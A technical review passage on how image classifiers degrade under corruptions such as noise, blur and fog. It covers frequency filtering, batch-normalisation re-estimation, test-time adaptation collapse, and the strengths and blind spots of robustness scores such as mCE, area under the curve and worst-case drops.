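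In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures containing only the highest frequencies. People could hardly see anything in these pictures, yet the networks classified more than half of them correctly. Ordinary training rewards a network for using high-frequency patterns because they help on clean images. When Yin and colleagues added single wave patterns of a fixed strength to clean pictures, a normally trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies.

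To test whether this reliance causes failures, they trained a ResNet-50 with a filter in front of it. A low-pass filter removes fast waves, and a high-pass filter removes slow ones. The table shows percent accuracy on ImageNet, with the corruption columns averaged over the five severity levels. It also includes two unfiltered networks with altered training.

| ResNet-50 version | Clean | Gaussian noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast |
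|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 76 | 45 | 42 | 57 | 44 |
| low-pass filter | 71 | 49 | 60 | 40 | 35 |
| high-pass filter | 75 | 40 | 35 | 65 | 49 |
| Gaussian noise in training | 74 | 70 | 52 | 47 | 36 |
| AutoAugment in training | 77 | 58 | 51 | 65 | 57 |

The low-pass filter raised accuracy under glass blur by 18 points. Since a filter can only remove information, the ordinary network must have been relying on detail that the blur had damaged. The same filter lowered accuracy in fog by 17 points, because fine detail is more useful there than the washed-out areas of light and dark.

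Reliance on fine detail explains less of the failure under noise. The low-pass filter keeps a square of 45 by 45 frequencies out of 224 by 224, or 4%, so it removes about 96% of the noise's energy, but accuracy under Gaussian noise rose by only 4 points. Adding noise during training raised it by 25 points, so most of that gain must come from something other than ignoring high frequencies.

Frequency is also a poor guide to what training will help with fog. Yin and colleagues built random noise that matched fog's average strength at each frequency and trained a network on it. The network's accuracy on real benchmark fog fell at all five severity levels. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies without losing much accuracy, but can't ignore low ones because so much of a photograph's content is there.

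In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) used the gradient of a network's output with respect to its input to measure which frequencies the network is sensitive to, and found that these depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. They then added a penalty to the training objective that changed these sensitivities, and accuracy on robustness tests improved. This gives more direct evidence of a cause than filtering the images does, because the images stay the same.

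### Stored averages that no longer fit

Many convolutional networks contain *batch normalisation* layers, which keep internal signals on a standard scale. For each feature map (the responses of one filter across the image), the layer subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation:

$$\hat z=\frac{z-\mu_s}{\sigma_s}$$

A batch normalisation layer subtracts a mean from its inputs and divides by a standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. During training, it calculates the mean and standard deviation from the current batch of images. After training, it normally uses stored values, $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$, estimated from the clean training set.

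Suppose a feature has a stored mean of 2 and a stored standard deviation of 1, and noise raises the actual mean to 4 and the actual standard deviation to 2. The normalised signal should have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but both are now 2. If the next step sets negative values to zero, as it does in a ResNet, about 84% of the values pass through instead of 50%. Later layers then receive activity unlike any they received in training, and the class scores go wrong even if the feature still responds more strongly to frogs than to buses.

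Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested this by replacing the stored values with ones calculated from the corrupted test images. This needs no labels and doesn't change the learned weights. It raised an ordinary ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7%. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently found a similar benefit.

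Surprisingly few images are enough. With eight, accuracy already reached 48.6%. For small batches, Schneider and colleagues mix the stored mean $\mu_s$ with the mean $\mu_t$ of the $n$ new images:

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

The variance is treated in the same way. The stored value is weighted as if it came from $N$ images. With $N=16$, using even a single corrupted image improved the result.

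Two control experiments support the explanation. Re-estimation brought no gain on clean ImageNet images, where the stored values already fit. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all corruptions and levels together, it reduced the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%, because the average of a batch that mixes fog with noise suits neither. Re-estimation would therefore help more with images from a camera in steady rain than with photographs uploaded to a website from thousands of phones.

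Even the rainy camera could have a problem if it sees mostly one kind of object, because the mean of 64 pictures of buses reflects the buses as well as the rain. Schneider and colleagues advise shuffling the test images so that each batch contains many classes, which a live camera can't do.

They conclude that shifted means and variances explain most of the damage from corruption, but the ResNet-50 figures suggest a smaller share. The network classifies about 76% of clean images correctly, so corruption lowers its accuracy by some 37 points. Re-estimation recovers 11.5 of those points, less than a third. Some of the remaining loss occurs because the images no longer contain the information needed to classify them, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

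Removing batch normalisation does not solve the problem either. ResNet-50 versions without it had an mCE of about 72, compared with 76.7 for the ordinary network and 62.2 for the ordinary network after re-estimation (lower is better). Schneider and colleagues think that internal signals shift in these networks too, but that the shift is harder to correct when no layer stores the averages separately. Re-estimation did not help networks trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, presumably because their stored averages already covered many poor-quality photographs. It left one network's mCE unchanged and made a larger network's slightly worse.

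Most newer architectures don't use batch normalisation, so this remedy isn't available for them. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) report that accuracy without adaptation at level 5 of ImageNet-C was 18.0% for ResNet-50, 28.3% for a small Swin transformer, 29.1% for a small ConvNeXt and 39.8% for ViT-B/16. The last three networks don't use batch normalisation and do better, but they also differ from ResNet-50 in architecture and training, so the missing layer may explain little of the improvement.

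### Adaptation that destroys the classifier

Re-estimating averages is the mildest form of *test-time adaptation*, in which a classifier adjusts itself to the images it meets in use. Stronger methods also change learned weights. Without labels, they need some substitute for the right answer, and a method called Tent uses confidence. For class probabilities $y_k$, it adjusts the scale and shift in the normalisation layers to reduce the entropy

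$$H=-\sum_k y_k\log y_k,$$

which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. At first this often helps, because most confident answers are right. But entropy also falls when the classifier becomes more confident in a wrong answer, and it reaches zero if the classifier gives the same answer to every image with full confidence. Each wrong update makes similar errors more likely in the next batch.

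Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) suspected in *RDumb* that existing tests were too short to show the long-term effects of adaptation. They built Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), in which every image has two ImageNet-C corruptions. One gradually replaces the other as their severities change in steps of a quarter of a level. The researchers used more than 463 million test classifications to choose the two severities at each step so that an unadapted ResNet-50 would keep about the same accuracy. Any long-term decline therefore comes from the adaptation and not from harder images.

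A CCC run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual sequence of level 5 corruptions. Press and colleagues ran CCC at three difficulties, each with three speeds of change and three corruption orders. They call a method *collapsed* if it ends up less accurate than the unadapted network. The table gives the mean accuracy of ResNet-50 in percent.

| Method | Usual level 5 sequence | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
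|---|---|---|---|---|
| no adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| re-estimated averages only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA, which ignores uncertain images and those that resemble earlier ones, performs very well on the shorter test but is close to useless on CCC-Medium. EATA adds a penalty for moving far from the original weights, and it didn't collapse with ResNet-50. With ViT-B/16, however, its accuracy on CCC-Medium was 38.5%, below the unadapted network's 42.0%. Re-estimation alone didn't collapse either, as expected, because it calculates new averages for each batch and so doesn't carry errors over from earlier ones.

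RDumb is ETA with the original weights restored after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. Resetting loses little because ETA reaches its best accuracy after only about 12,500 images, so the classifier is well adapted for most of each 64,000-image cycle. The exact interval matters little. On separate test corruptions, accuracy was 46.0% with resets every 500 batches, 46.7% with 1,000 and 46.4% with 2,000. The reset also worked for ViT-B/16, which reached 50.2% on CCC-Medium.

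Other methods try to stabilise adaptation with a *teacher*, a second copy of the network whose answers serve as labels for the first copy, the *student*. The teacher's weights are a slow average of the student's:

$$\theta^{\text{teacher}}_n=\beta\,\theta^{\text{teacher}}_{n-1}+(1-\beta)\,\theta^{\text{student}}_n$$

With the usual $\beta=0.999$, the original weights make up 37% of the teacher after 1,000 updates but less than 1% after 5,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students' weights, including their errors.

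Sójka and colleagues repeated the level 5 sequence 20 times. With one simple training objective, the student's average accuracy was 27.3% over a single pass but only 7.9% over all 20. When they froze the teacher at its original weights ($\beta=1$), the student averaged 28.8% over a single pass and 31.3% over all 20. Freezing the teacher was the only change and it prevented the collapse, which is good evidence that the teacher's drift was the cause.

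Freezing the teacher also limits how much the student can improve. In CoTTA, a full method built around a slowly changing teacher, freezing that teacher cut accuracy over the 20 passes from 52.8% to 35.4%. A teacher with $\beta=0.9999$ beat the frozen one over 20 passes but fell well below it over 100. The best method therefore depends on how long the classifier will run, and can't be identified from short tests alone. RDumb still had the highest average in this 2026 comparison with batches of 64 images, though a frozen-teacher method did better with batches of 10.

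Teacher-based adaptation helped the newer architectures less. Even when Sójka and colleagues used labels to find the best learning rate, the best result was 43.5% for ViT-B/16, 33.4% for ConvNeXt and 30.9% for Swin, gains of 3 to 4 points. One method, PETAL, made ConvNeXt and Swin less accurate than they were without adaptation. Freezing its teacher reduced this loss but didn't eliminate it.

An adapting classifier's accuracy at a given severity also depends on the images it has processed since its last reset, so it doesn't have a single robustness curve. A tester who measures a curve on a few thousand images learns little about how the same system will perform after a month in use.

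### Outputs that stop depending on the image

As an image becomes less like the training data, a network's output may settle towards a constant. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found this tendency across eight datasets, including a corrupted version of CIFAR-10. The constant was often close to the best answer that a network could give without looking at its input:

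$$f^*_{\text{constant}}=\arg\min_{f}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal L(f,y_i)$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the training loss and $y_i$ are the training labels. For an ordinary classifier, the solution gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training set. With ten equally common classes, that is 10% each.

Kang and colleagues added noise to images or rotated them, and traced the effect through the layers of small networks. Each layer multiplies its incoming features by a matrix of weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. Training had tuned the matrices to the few directions in which features of familiar images vary. Features of unfamiliar images pointed partly in other directions, so each multiplication preserved less of their signal than it did for familiar images, and this gap grew from layer to layer. In the final layers, the biases had more influence on the result than the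 features did. When they set the features near the end of the network to zero, so that only the biases remained, the output was close to the constant.

These measurements fit the explanation, and the paper proves part of it for a simplified type of network. But showing that shrinking features cause the errors would require restoring the features' size and checking whether accuracy recovers.

Kang and colleagues changed the constant itself by training networks to predict a reward of +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten classes, always naming the same class earns an average of $0.1\times1+0.9\times(-4)=-3.5$, so declining is the best choice without any information from the image. As noise increased, the networks' predictions moved towards these values and they declined more often. Changing the loss function had changed where the output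 settled, as expected from the explanation.

A classifier can assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes and still give the same answer for every image, because it reports only the most probable class. With ten classes, if noise leaves "bottle" at 11% and each of the others just below 10% on every image, the answer is always "bottle".

Geirhos and colleagues observed this kind of concentration in three pretrained networks, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. They used a test set with 16 equally common classes and measured the entropy of the answers, which is 4 bits when all classes are chosen equally often and 0 when only one is chosen. People kept using all the classes about equally as the images got worse, while the networks increasingly favoured a few.

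Their results don't fit a single constant, however, because the network's wrong answer depended on the corruption. ResNet-152 answered "bottle" under strong uniform noise, but "dog" or "bird" when the researchers scrambled the positions of the wave patterns in an image. They obtained the 16 scores by adding up the probabilities of the matching ImageNet classes, and ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds. If all its classes had become equally likely, the answer under noise should have been "dog". So either the output hadn't yet reached the constant, or the noise produced features that resemble bottles.

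The evidence comes mostly from older designs. Kang and colleagues used ResNet and VGG networks for images, and a transformer only for text. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) reuses Geirhos and colleagues' images, human answers and three pretrained networks to compare which classes people and machines confuse.

### What the network saw in training

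Training on a corruption is the most reliable way to delay failure under that corruption. For the noise-trained network in the ResNet-50 table above, Yin and colleagues added Gaussian noise of random strength between 0 and 0.4 to the training images. Accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 45% to 70%, but fell by 2 points on clean images, 10 in fog and 9 under reduced contrast.

How far the benefit spreads is harder to predict. The networks of Geirhos and colleagues that failed on uniform noise had trained on salt-and-pepper noise among their eight distortions, and the reverse was also true. Yin and colleagues got a much better result on CIFAR-10. They trained networks on all available corruptions except one, then tested them on the missing one, again averaging over five levels:

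| Corruption left out of training | Ordinary training (%) | Trained on the other corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 54 | 90 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 85 |
| Contrast | 82 | 90 |
| Fog | 90 | 91 |

Impulse noise is much like salt-and-pepper noise, so the two studies appear to disagree, but several differences between them could explain this. The CIFAR-10 networks had trained on two other kinds of noise and several kinds of blur, always at the same severity level as the test. Geirhos and colleagues used a wider range of noise strengths. They also converted images to greyscale and cut their contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise, which makes the noise much stronger relative to the image.

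Similarity between training and test corruptions seems to matter, though people are poor judges of it. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie reported in 2021 that *augmentations*, the random changes developers make to training images, help mainly with corruptions that resemble them, as measured by a neural network's responses. They also built new versions of the corrupted CIFAR and ImageNet test sets, using the ten corruptions that, according to Wang and colleagues, look least like the original ones. These include checkerboards, sparkles and the ripples of light seen at the bottom of a swimming pool. If a classifier improves on ImageNet-C but not on these, it has probably trained on corruptions similar to those in ImageNet-C.

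More varied augmentation can avoid some of the trade-offs. AutoAugment applies image changes that an automatic search selected for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because the benchmark tests both, and the reduced version still improved every column of their ImageNet results shown above. However, some of the remaining changes redistribute an image's brightness values, so contrast changes may not have been entirely new to the network.

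*Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on three datasets of small greyscale images, showing digits, clothes and Japanese characters. The researchers replaced each pixel of a training image with random noise with probability $p$ and left the labels correct. With 80% of the pixels replaced, people could barely recognise anything in the images, but the trained networks classified about 70% or more of the clean test images correctly in all three datasets.

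Their calculation for very wide networks shows what such a network learns. When hardly any signal remains, it compares a test image $x$ with the average training image $\bar x^{\,i}$ of each class $i$, after subtracting the overall average $\bar x$, and chooses the best match:

$$i^*=\arg\max_i\ \frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}x_k\big(\bar x^{\,i}_k-\bar x_k\big)$$

The sum runs over the $d$ pixels. Noise that differs from image to image largely cancels in an average, so the average can show a shape that isn't visible in any single training image. The signal-to-noise ratio grows as $(1-p)^2\,d\,N/C$, where $N/C$ is the number of training images per class. If the surviving share of pixels, $1-p$, falls from 10% to 5%, a network needs four times as many training images per class to compensate.

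Class averages work for centred digits because examples of the same digit look alike. The rule would work badly on ImageNet, where averaging a thousand photographs of buses taken from all angles would produce little more than a blur. The networks in the experiments were also small and fully connected, without the convolutional filters or attention used in modern image classifiers.

Tahmassebpur and colleagues also corrupted the test digits. At each level of test corruption, the most accurate network had trained on about the same level, so training on clean digits was best only for clean tests. A developer who expects a narrow range of conditions should therefore train for that range, while one who expects everything from clean to heavily corrupted images has to accept a compromise.

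### A later drop or a gentler one

An intervention can improve a robustness curve by moving the drop to a higher severity or by making it less steep. The two are easy to confuse because the difference can depend on the scale. Suppose that, after better training, a network tolerates twice as much noise at every level of accuracy:

$$A_{\text{new}}(\sigma)=A_{\text{old}}(\sigma/2)$$

The new curve is half as steep at the same accuracy on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic axis it has the same shape and is shifted to the right.

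The accuracy lost between two fixed conditions doesn't depend on the axis, so it allows a fairer comparison. Press and colleagues' three difficulty settings are such conditions, and the table shows how much accuracy ResNet-50 loses between them, in percentage points.

| Method | Easy to Medium | Medium to Hard |
|---|---|---|
| no adaptation | 16.8 | 15.8 |
| re-estimated averages only | 14.7 | 21.1 |
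| RDumb | 10.4 | 29.3 |

Adaptation delays the loss here. With RDumb, the network loses less accuracy than the unadapted network between Easy and Medium, but almost twice as much between Medium and Hard. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because the unadapted network has only 17.3 points left to lose at Medium. But ViT-B/16, which starts from 42.0%, shows a similar pattern, losing 20.0 points between Medium and Hard without adaptation and 26.4 with RDumb.

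Training on noise also moves the drop, at least for the kind of noise used in training. For ImageNet, Yin and colleagues published only an average over the five noise levels, but it is high enough to limit how far accuracy could have fallen at any one level. The noise-trained network classified 74.3% of clean images correctly and averaged 69.6% on noisy ones, compared with 45% for the ordinary network. Even if the noise-trained network had stayed at 74.3% through the first four levels, its accuracy at level 5 would still be 51%. Level 5 has a σ of 0.38 and training used noise up to 0.4, so the average doesn't show how steeply accuracy falls beyond the training range.

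The wrong training can bring the drop forward. Yin and colleagues give results by level for the network that they trained on noise with the frequencies of fog. On CIFAR-10 images with fog, accuracy in percent was as follows:

| Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| with fog-like noise | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

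The ordinary network stays above 90% accuracy through level 4, while the network trained on fog-like noise falls below 90% by level 2. The fog-trained network also loses more accuracy in every interval. Between levels 4 and 5, it loses 25 points and the ordinary network loses 16.

There is less evidence for a gentler drop. Schneider and colleagues' headline gain of 11.5 points is an average over all severity levels, so either a later drop or a gentler one could have produced it. DeiT3 declined more gradually than ConvNeXt on Dünkel and colleagues' generated paintings, but the two networks differ in both architecture and training, so we can't tell what made the decline gentler. To find out, researchers would have to change one thing at a time and publish accuracy at each severity, well past the point where the improved network starts to fail.

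## What summary scores keep and what they hide

An average over severity levels hides whether a drop came later or became gentler, and it hides other differences too. For example, suppose we give two classifiers, A and B, the same test, which applies one corruption at five severity levels.

| Accuracy (%) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 78 | 75 | 40 | 12 | 57 |
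| B | 73 | 65 | 57 | 49 | 41 | 57 |
| A minus B | 7 | 13 | 18 | −9 | −29 | 0 |

A's accuracy plateaus and then drops steeply, while B's falls by 8 points per level. If a user's *acceptance threshold*, the lowest accuracy the user will accept, is 70%, A is good enough through level 3 and B only at level 1. If the threshold is 30%, B is good enough at every level, but A fails at level 5.

Which classifier makes fewer errors in use depends on how often each level occurs. If level $s$ makes up a share $w_s$ of the images, A's expected lead in percentage points is

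$$7w_1+13w_2+18w_3-9w_4-29w_5$$

The plain average gives each of the five severity levels a weight of 20%, and A and B score the same. If the levels instead occur with frequencies of 60, 25, 10, 4 and 1%, expected accuracy is 76.7% for A and 68.1% for B. With the frequencies reversed, it is 28.6% for A and 45.9% for B.

### Corruption Error and mCE

ImageNet-C's own score starts from errors instead of correct answers. For a classifier $f$, let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the top-1 error under corruption $c$ at level $s$. Hendrycks and Dietterich define the *Corruption Error* as

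$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^5E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^5E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, has an average error of 88.6% under Gaussian noise, so its errors over the five levels sum to 443 points. The errors of A and B each sum to 215. If the corruption in the example is Gaussian noise, both get a Corruption Error of 215/443, or 48.5%. Because the formula sums the errors before dividing, a classifier with A's five scores in any other order would also get 48.5%.

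The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 Corruption Errors. AlexNet's mCE is 100% by definition, and in 2019 ResNet-50's was 76.7%. ResNet-50's average error rate, worked out from the published figures, was about 61%, compared with 79% for AlexNet, so mCE is not the percentage of images a model gets wrong. Random guessing would give an mCE of about 129%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors because some corruptions are harder than others, as fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. The division also gives more weight to corruptions on which AlexNet makes fewer errors. If a classifier's average error under corruption $c$ falls by one percentage point, its mCE falls by $1/(15\bar E_c)$ points, where $\bar E_c$ is AlexNet's average error under $c$, as a fraction. The last column of the table applies to the relative mCE, explained below.

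| Corruption | AlexNet's average error (%) | Effect of one point on mCE | Effect of one point on relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 56.5 | 0.118 | 0.51 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 0.110 | 0.39 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 0.081 | 0.17 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 0.072 | 0.14 |

The mCE gives more weight to corruptions on which AlexNet, a network from 2012, made fewer errors. Removing 7 points of error under brightness therefore improves the score more than removing 10 points under impulse noise. Nothing about real cameras justifies this weighting.

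Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline would work, even one that is always wrong, which would turn the mCE into the plain average error. As *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) points out, the choice doesn't affect the ranking within one corruption, because every classifier's errors are divided by the same number. But it can change the ranking when scores are averaged across corruptions. Suppose one classifier leads by 7 points under brightness, another leads by 10 under impulse noise, and they tie on everything else. The first has the better mCE with AlexNet as the baseline, but the second does with the always-wrong baseline.

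Papers use different reference models to calculate mCE. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* divides by the errors of a ResNet-18, and Saxena and colleagues divide by those of Gemma-3-12B, a vision-language model. mCE values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same reference model and the same corruptions.

### Relative mCE

A classifier can have a low mCE just because it is accurate on clean images. To measure the decline itself, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the clean error at every level:

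$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^5\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^5\big(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

The relative mCE is the average of the relative corruption errors over the 15 corruptions. ResNet-50's was 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100%. ResNet-50 made far fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its accuracy fell by about 37 points under corruption, while AlexNet's fell by about 35. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the improvement on corrupted images from AlexNet to ResNet-50 came from better accuracy in general.

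The weights are even more unequal in relative mCE. AlexNet lost only 13 points under brightness but 49 under impulse noise, so a point lost under brightness counts almost four times as much as one lost under impulse noise. A single corruption can therefore have a large effect on the score. SqueezeNet, a small network, had a relative mCE of 117.9%, and about half of the excess over 100% came from JPEG compression. ResNet-50's ratio is about 105% with or without the weights.

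A more basic problem is that a poor classifier has less accuracy to lose. One that guesses at random on every image loses nothing and gets a relative mCE of zero. Suppose A classifies 82% of clean images correctly and B classifies 76% correctly. Their average losses are 25 and 19 points, so B looks more robust, although both are right on 57% of the corrupted images. If their clean accuracies were equal, they would tie again, and the score would not distinguish A's steep drop from B's steady decline.

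*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* avoids a reference network by comparing ranks. It subtracts a model's rank on clean images from its rank at one noise strength, so a negative score means the model has moved up. The paper justifies this score by assuming that accuracy falls almost linearly over the tested range. The accuracies of A and B don't fall that way. A ranks first on clean images and through level 3, so both models score zero up to that level, but B moves ahead at level 4.

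### The area under the curve

Shen and colleagues replace the five levels with the whole range of visual change $v$, the scale from 0 to 1 on which they compared people and networks. If $s_a(v)$ is the smoothed accuracy curve, their score is the area under it:

$$\hat R_a=\int_0^1 s_a(v)\,dv$$

This average is the accuracy to expect if every amount of visual change is equally common. The researchers first estimate the curve, fixing its left end at the accuracy on clean images, and then average over it. Having many images at one amount of visual change therefore makes the curve more precise there without giving that part more weight. An average over ImageNet-C images, by contrast, gives more weight to the amounts of visual change that its settings produce most often.

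Shen and colleagues also counted how many of their 40 bands of visual change ImageNet-C covers, treating a band as covered if it contained at least 20 images.

| Corruption | Covered by ImageNet-C | Covered by Shen and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 56% | 97% |
| Shot noise | 46% | 59% |
| Gaussian noise | 44% | 87% |
| Motion blur | 33% | 97% |

ImageNet-C has five times as many images per corruption, but their visual change values are closer together. Under Gaussian noise, almost none of the images has a visual change below 0.5.

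ImageNet-C leaves out mild noise, which changes some rankings. SIN, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet pictures repainted in the style of artworks, is more accurate on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise than SIN_IN_IN, which was also trained on ordinary photographs. Over the full range of noise, however, SIN_IN_IN has the larger area under its robustness curve. Two versions of another network, NoisyMix, score almost the same on ImageNet-C, but the newer one has the larger area. Shen and colleagues attribute both results to the missing mild noise.

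The area doesn't necessarily give the right ranking for every user. Weighting every amount of visual change equally is also a choice, and someone whose camera always produces heavy noise may be better served by ImageNet-C. Shen and colleagues suggest other weights for special uses, such as giving heavy snow more weight for a system in the Arctic. Their score also relies on the fitted curve where images are missing, as with shot noise, and it can't handle changes such as rotation, because its quality metric applies only to changes in pixel values.

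With only a few levels, testers usually join the points with straight lines. *ContextShift* (2026), a test for object detectors, does this and divides by performance on clean images, $P_{\text{clean}}$:

$$\mathrm{rAUC}=\frac{1}{P_{\text{clean}}\,(s_n-s_1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{P(s_i)+P(s_{i+1})}{2}\,(s_{i+1}-s_i)$$

For A and B, the winner depends on the details. The second and third rows of the table leave out the division by $P_{\text{clean}}$.

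| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average over levels | 57.0 | 57.0 |
| Area, levels evenly spaced | 59.8 | 57.0 |
| Area, levels spaced by ImageNet-C's Gaussian σ | 51.6 | 53.5 |
| Area, levels evenly spaced, divided by clean accuracy | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The first area breaks the tie in A's favour because joining the points with straight lines gives the two end levels half the weight of the others, and level 5 is A's worst. The σ scale stretches the interval between levels 4 and 5, where B is ahead, so that interval counts for more. An area is easier to interpret if the axis has a natural unit. *OASIC* (2026) uses an area to summarise how well classifiers cope as objects in front of the target hide more of it.

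### Threshold crossings and the largest drop

Someone with a definite acceptance threshold $h$ can ask directly where accuracy falls below it:

$$s_h=\min\{\,s:A(s)<h\,\}$$

The order of A and B depends on $h$.

| Acceptance threshold | A first falls below at | B first falls below at |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | level 4 | level 2 |
| 60% | level 4 | level 3 |
| 50% | level 4 | level 4 |
| 45% | level 4 | level 5 |
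| 30% | level 5 | not reached |

Locating a crossing precisely requires closely spaced severities, particularly on a steep curve. The test shows only that A crosses 70% somewhere between levels 3 and 4. Sampling error matters more on a gentle curve, because an accuracy error of $\delta$ moves the crossing by about $\delta/|A'(s)|$, where $A'(s)$ is the slope of the accuracy curve. An error of one percentage point moves B's crossing by 1/8 of a level and A's by about 1/35.

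In *A Suite of Incremental Image Degradation Operators for Testing Image Classification Algorithms*, Swingler (2022) degraded 590 ImageNet images in 14 ways, using a finer scale of 30 levels for each, and recorded how much degradation brought accuracy down to 50%.

| Change needed to reach 50% accuracy | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet B0 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels given a random colour | 8% | 16% | 24% |
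| Small black boxes | 90 | 224 | 176 |
| Rounds of blurring | 4 | 2 | 5 |

EfficientNet B0 tolerated twice as many recoloured pixels as ResNet-50 but only half as many rounds of blurring. These figures are useful because they describe changes to the images rather than a severity level. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Swingler chose images that ResNet-50 classified correctly, so it was certain to start at 100% accuracy. The images also came from the ImageNet training set, so all three networks had probably seen them before.

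Accuracy that falls below a threshold may recover at higher severity. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* notes that its "breaking threshold" for medical models therefore marks only the first crossing, and it assigns no value if the model never crosses. *Predicting the Reliability of an Image Classifier under Image Distortion* (2024) avoids this problem by labeling each tested condition reliable if accuracy there is at least $h$. This also works for combinations of distortions, such as a rotated picture that is also too bright, which have no single severity scale.

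Missing values make scores hard to average. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz et al., 2026) tests models that estimate quantities such as heart rate from other sensors. It records the lowest severity at which any sensor fault makes a model no better than always predicting the training average. A model that never gets that bad has no such severity, so the paper averages ranks instead, with all such models tied for first.

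The *largest drop* between adjacent levels is a simple way to detect a steep drop:

$$D=\max_s\big(A(s)-A(s+1)\big)$$

The largest drop between adjacent severity levels is 35 points for A and 8 for B, so it separates two curves that the mCE can't. But it depends on the uneven spacing of the levels, and testing halfway between levels 3 and 4 might split A's drop into two smaller ones. It also tends to be too large when the test set is small, because the largest measured drop is often one that sampling error has inflated. And it doesn't show whether accuracy fell because of a weakness in the classifier or because the image became unrecognisable. In *SnapBench*, people could still identify the target in 95% of the most degraded images of the "gradual" types, far more than for the "cliff" types, so a gradual loss of accuracy can be more avoidable than a sudden one.

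*Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024) reports several features of each curve separately, including a "first-drop" score, the range of error and the average error. A and B have the same average error, but the range across the five levels is 68 points for A and 32 for B.

### Scores for the worst conditions

Averages over many corruptions can hide a few bad failures. Saxena and colleagues therefore report *tail scores*, which describe the worst results. Their test of vision-language models has 133 conditions, counting each corruption at each severity separately. For corruption $k$ at severity $s$, let $\Delta_{k,s}$ be the accuracy on clean images minus the accuracy in that condition. The *worst-case drop* is the largest of these losses, and the *severe-failure rate* is the share of conditions that cost more than a tenth of the clean accuracy:

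$$\text{worst-case drop}=\max_{k,s}\Delta_{k,s},\qquad \text{severe-failure rate}=\frac{\#\{(k,s):\Delta_{k,s}>0.1\,A_{\text{clean}}\}}{133}$$

They also report *Worst@Low*, the largest drop at low severity, and *Benign@Low*, the share of low-severity corruptions that cost at most one point. Four of the nine models that they compared on MMBench had these scores:

| Model | mCE (%) | Worst-case drop (points) | Severe-failure rate (%) | Worst@Low (points) | Benign@Low (%) |
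|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 62.9 | 29.4 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 88.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 77.5 | 26.3 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 88.1 |
| Molmo2-8B | 78.2 | 33.9 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 90.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 92.0 | 29.4 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 88.1 |

Molmo2-8B had half as many severe failures as InternVL3.5-14B (6 versus 12), but its worst failure was larger. A and B show the same pattern. With the clean accuracies assumed above, A fails severely at two of the five levels and B at four, but A's worst drop is 70 points and B's is 35.

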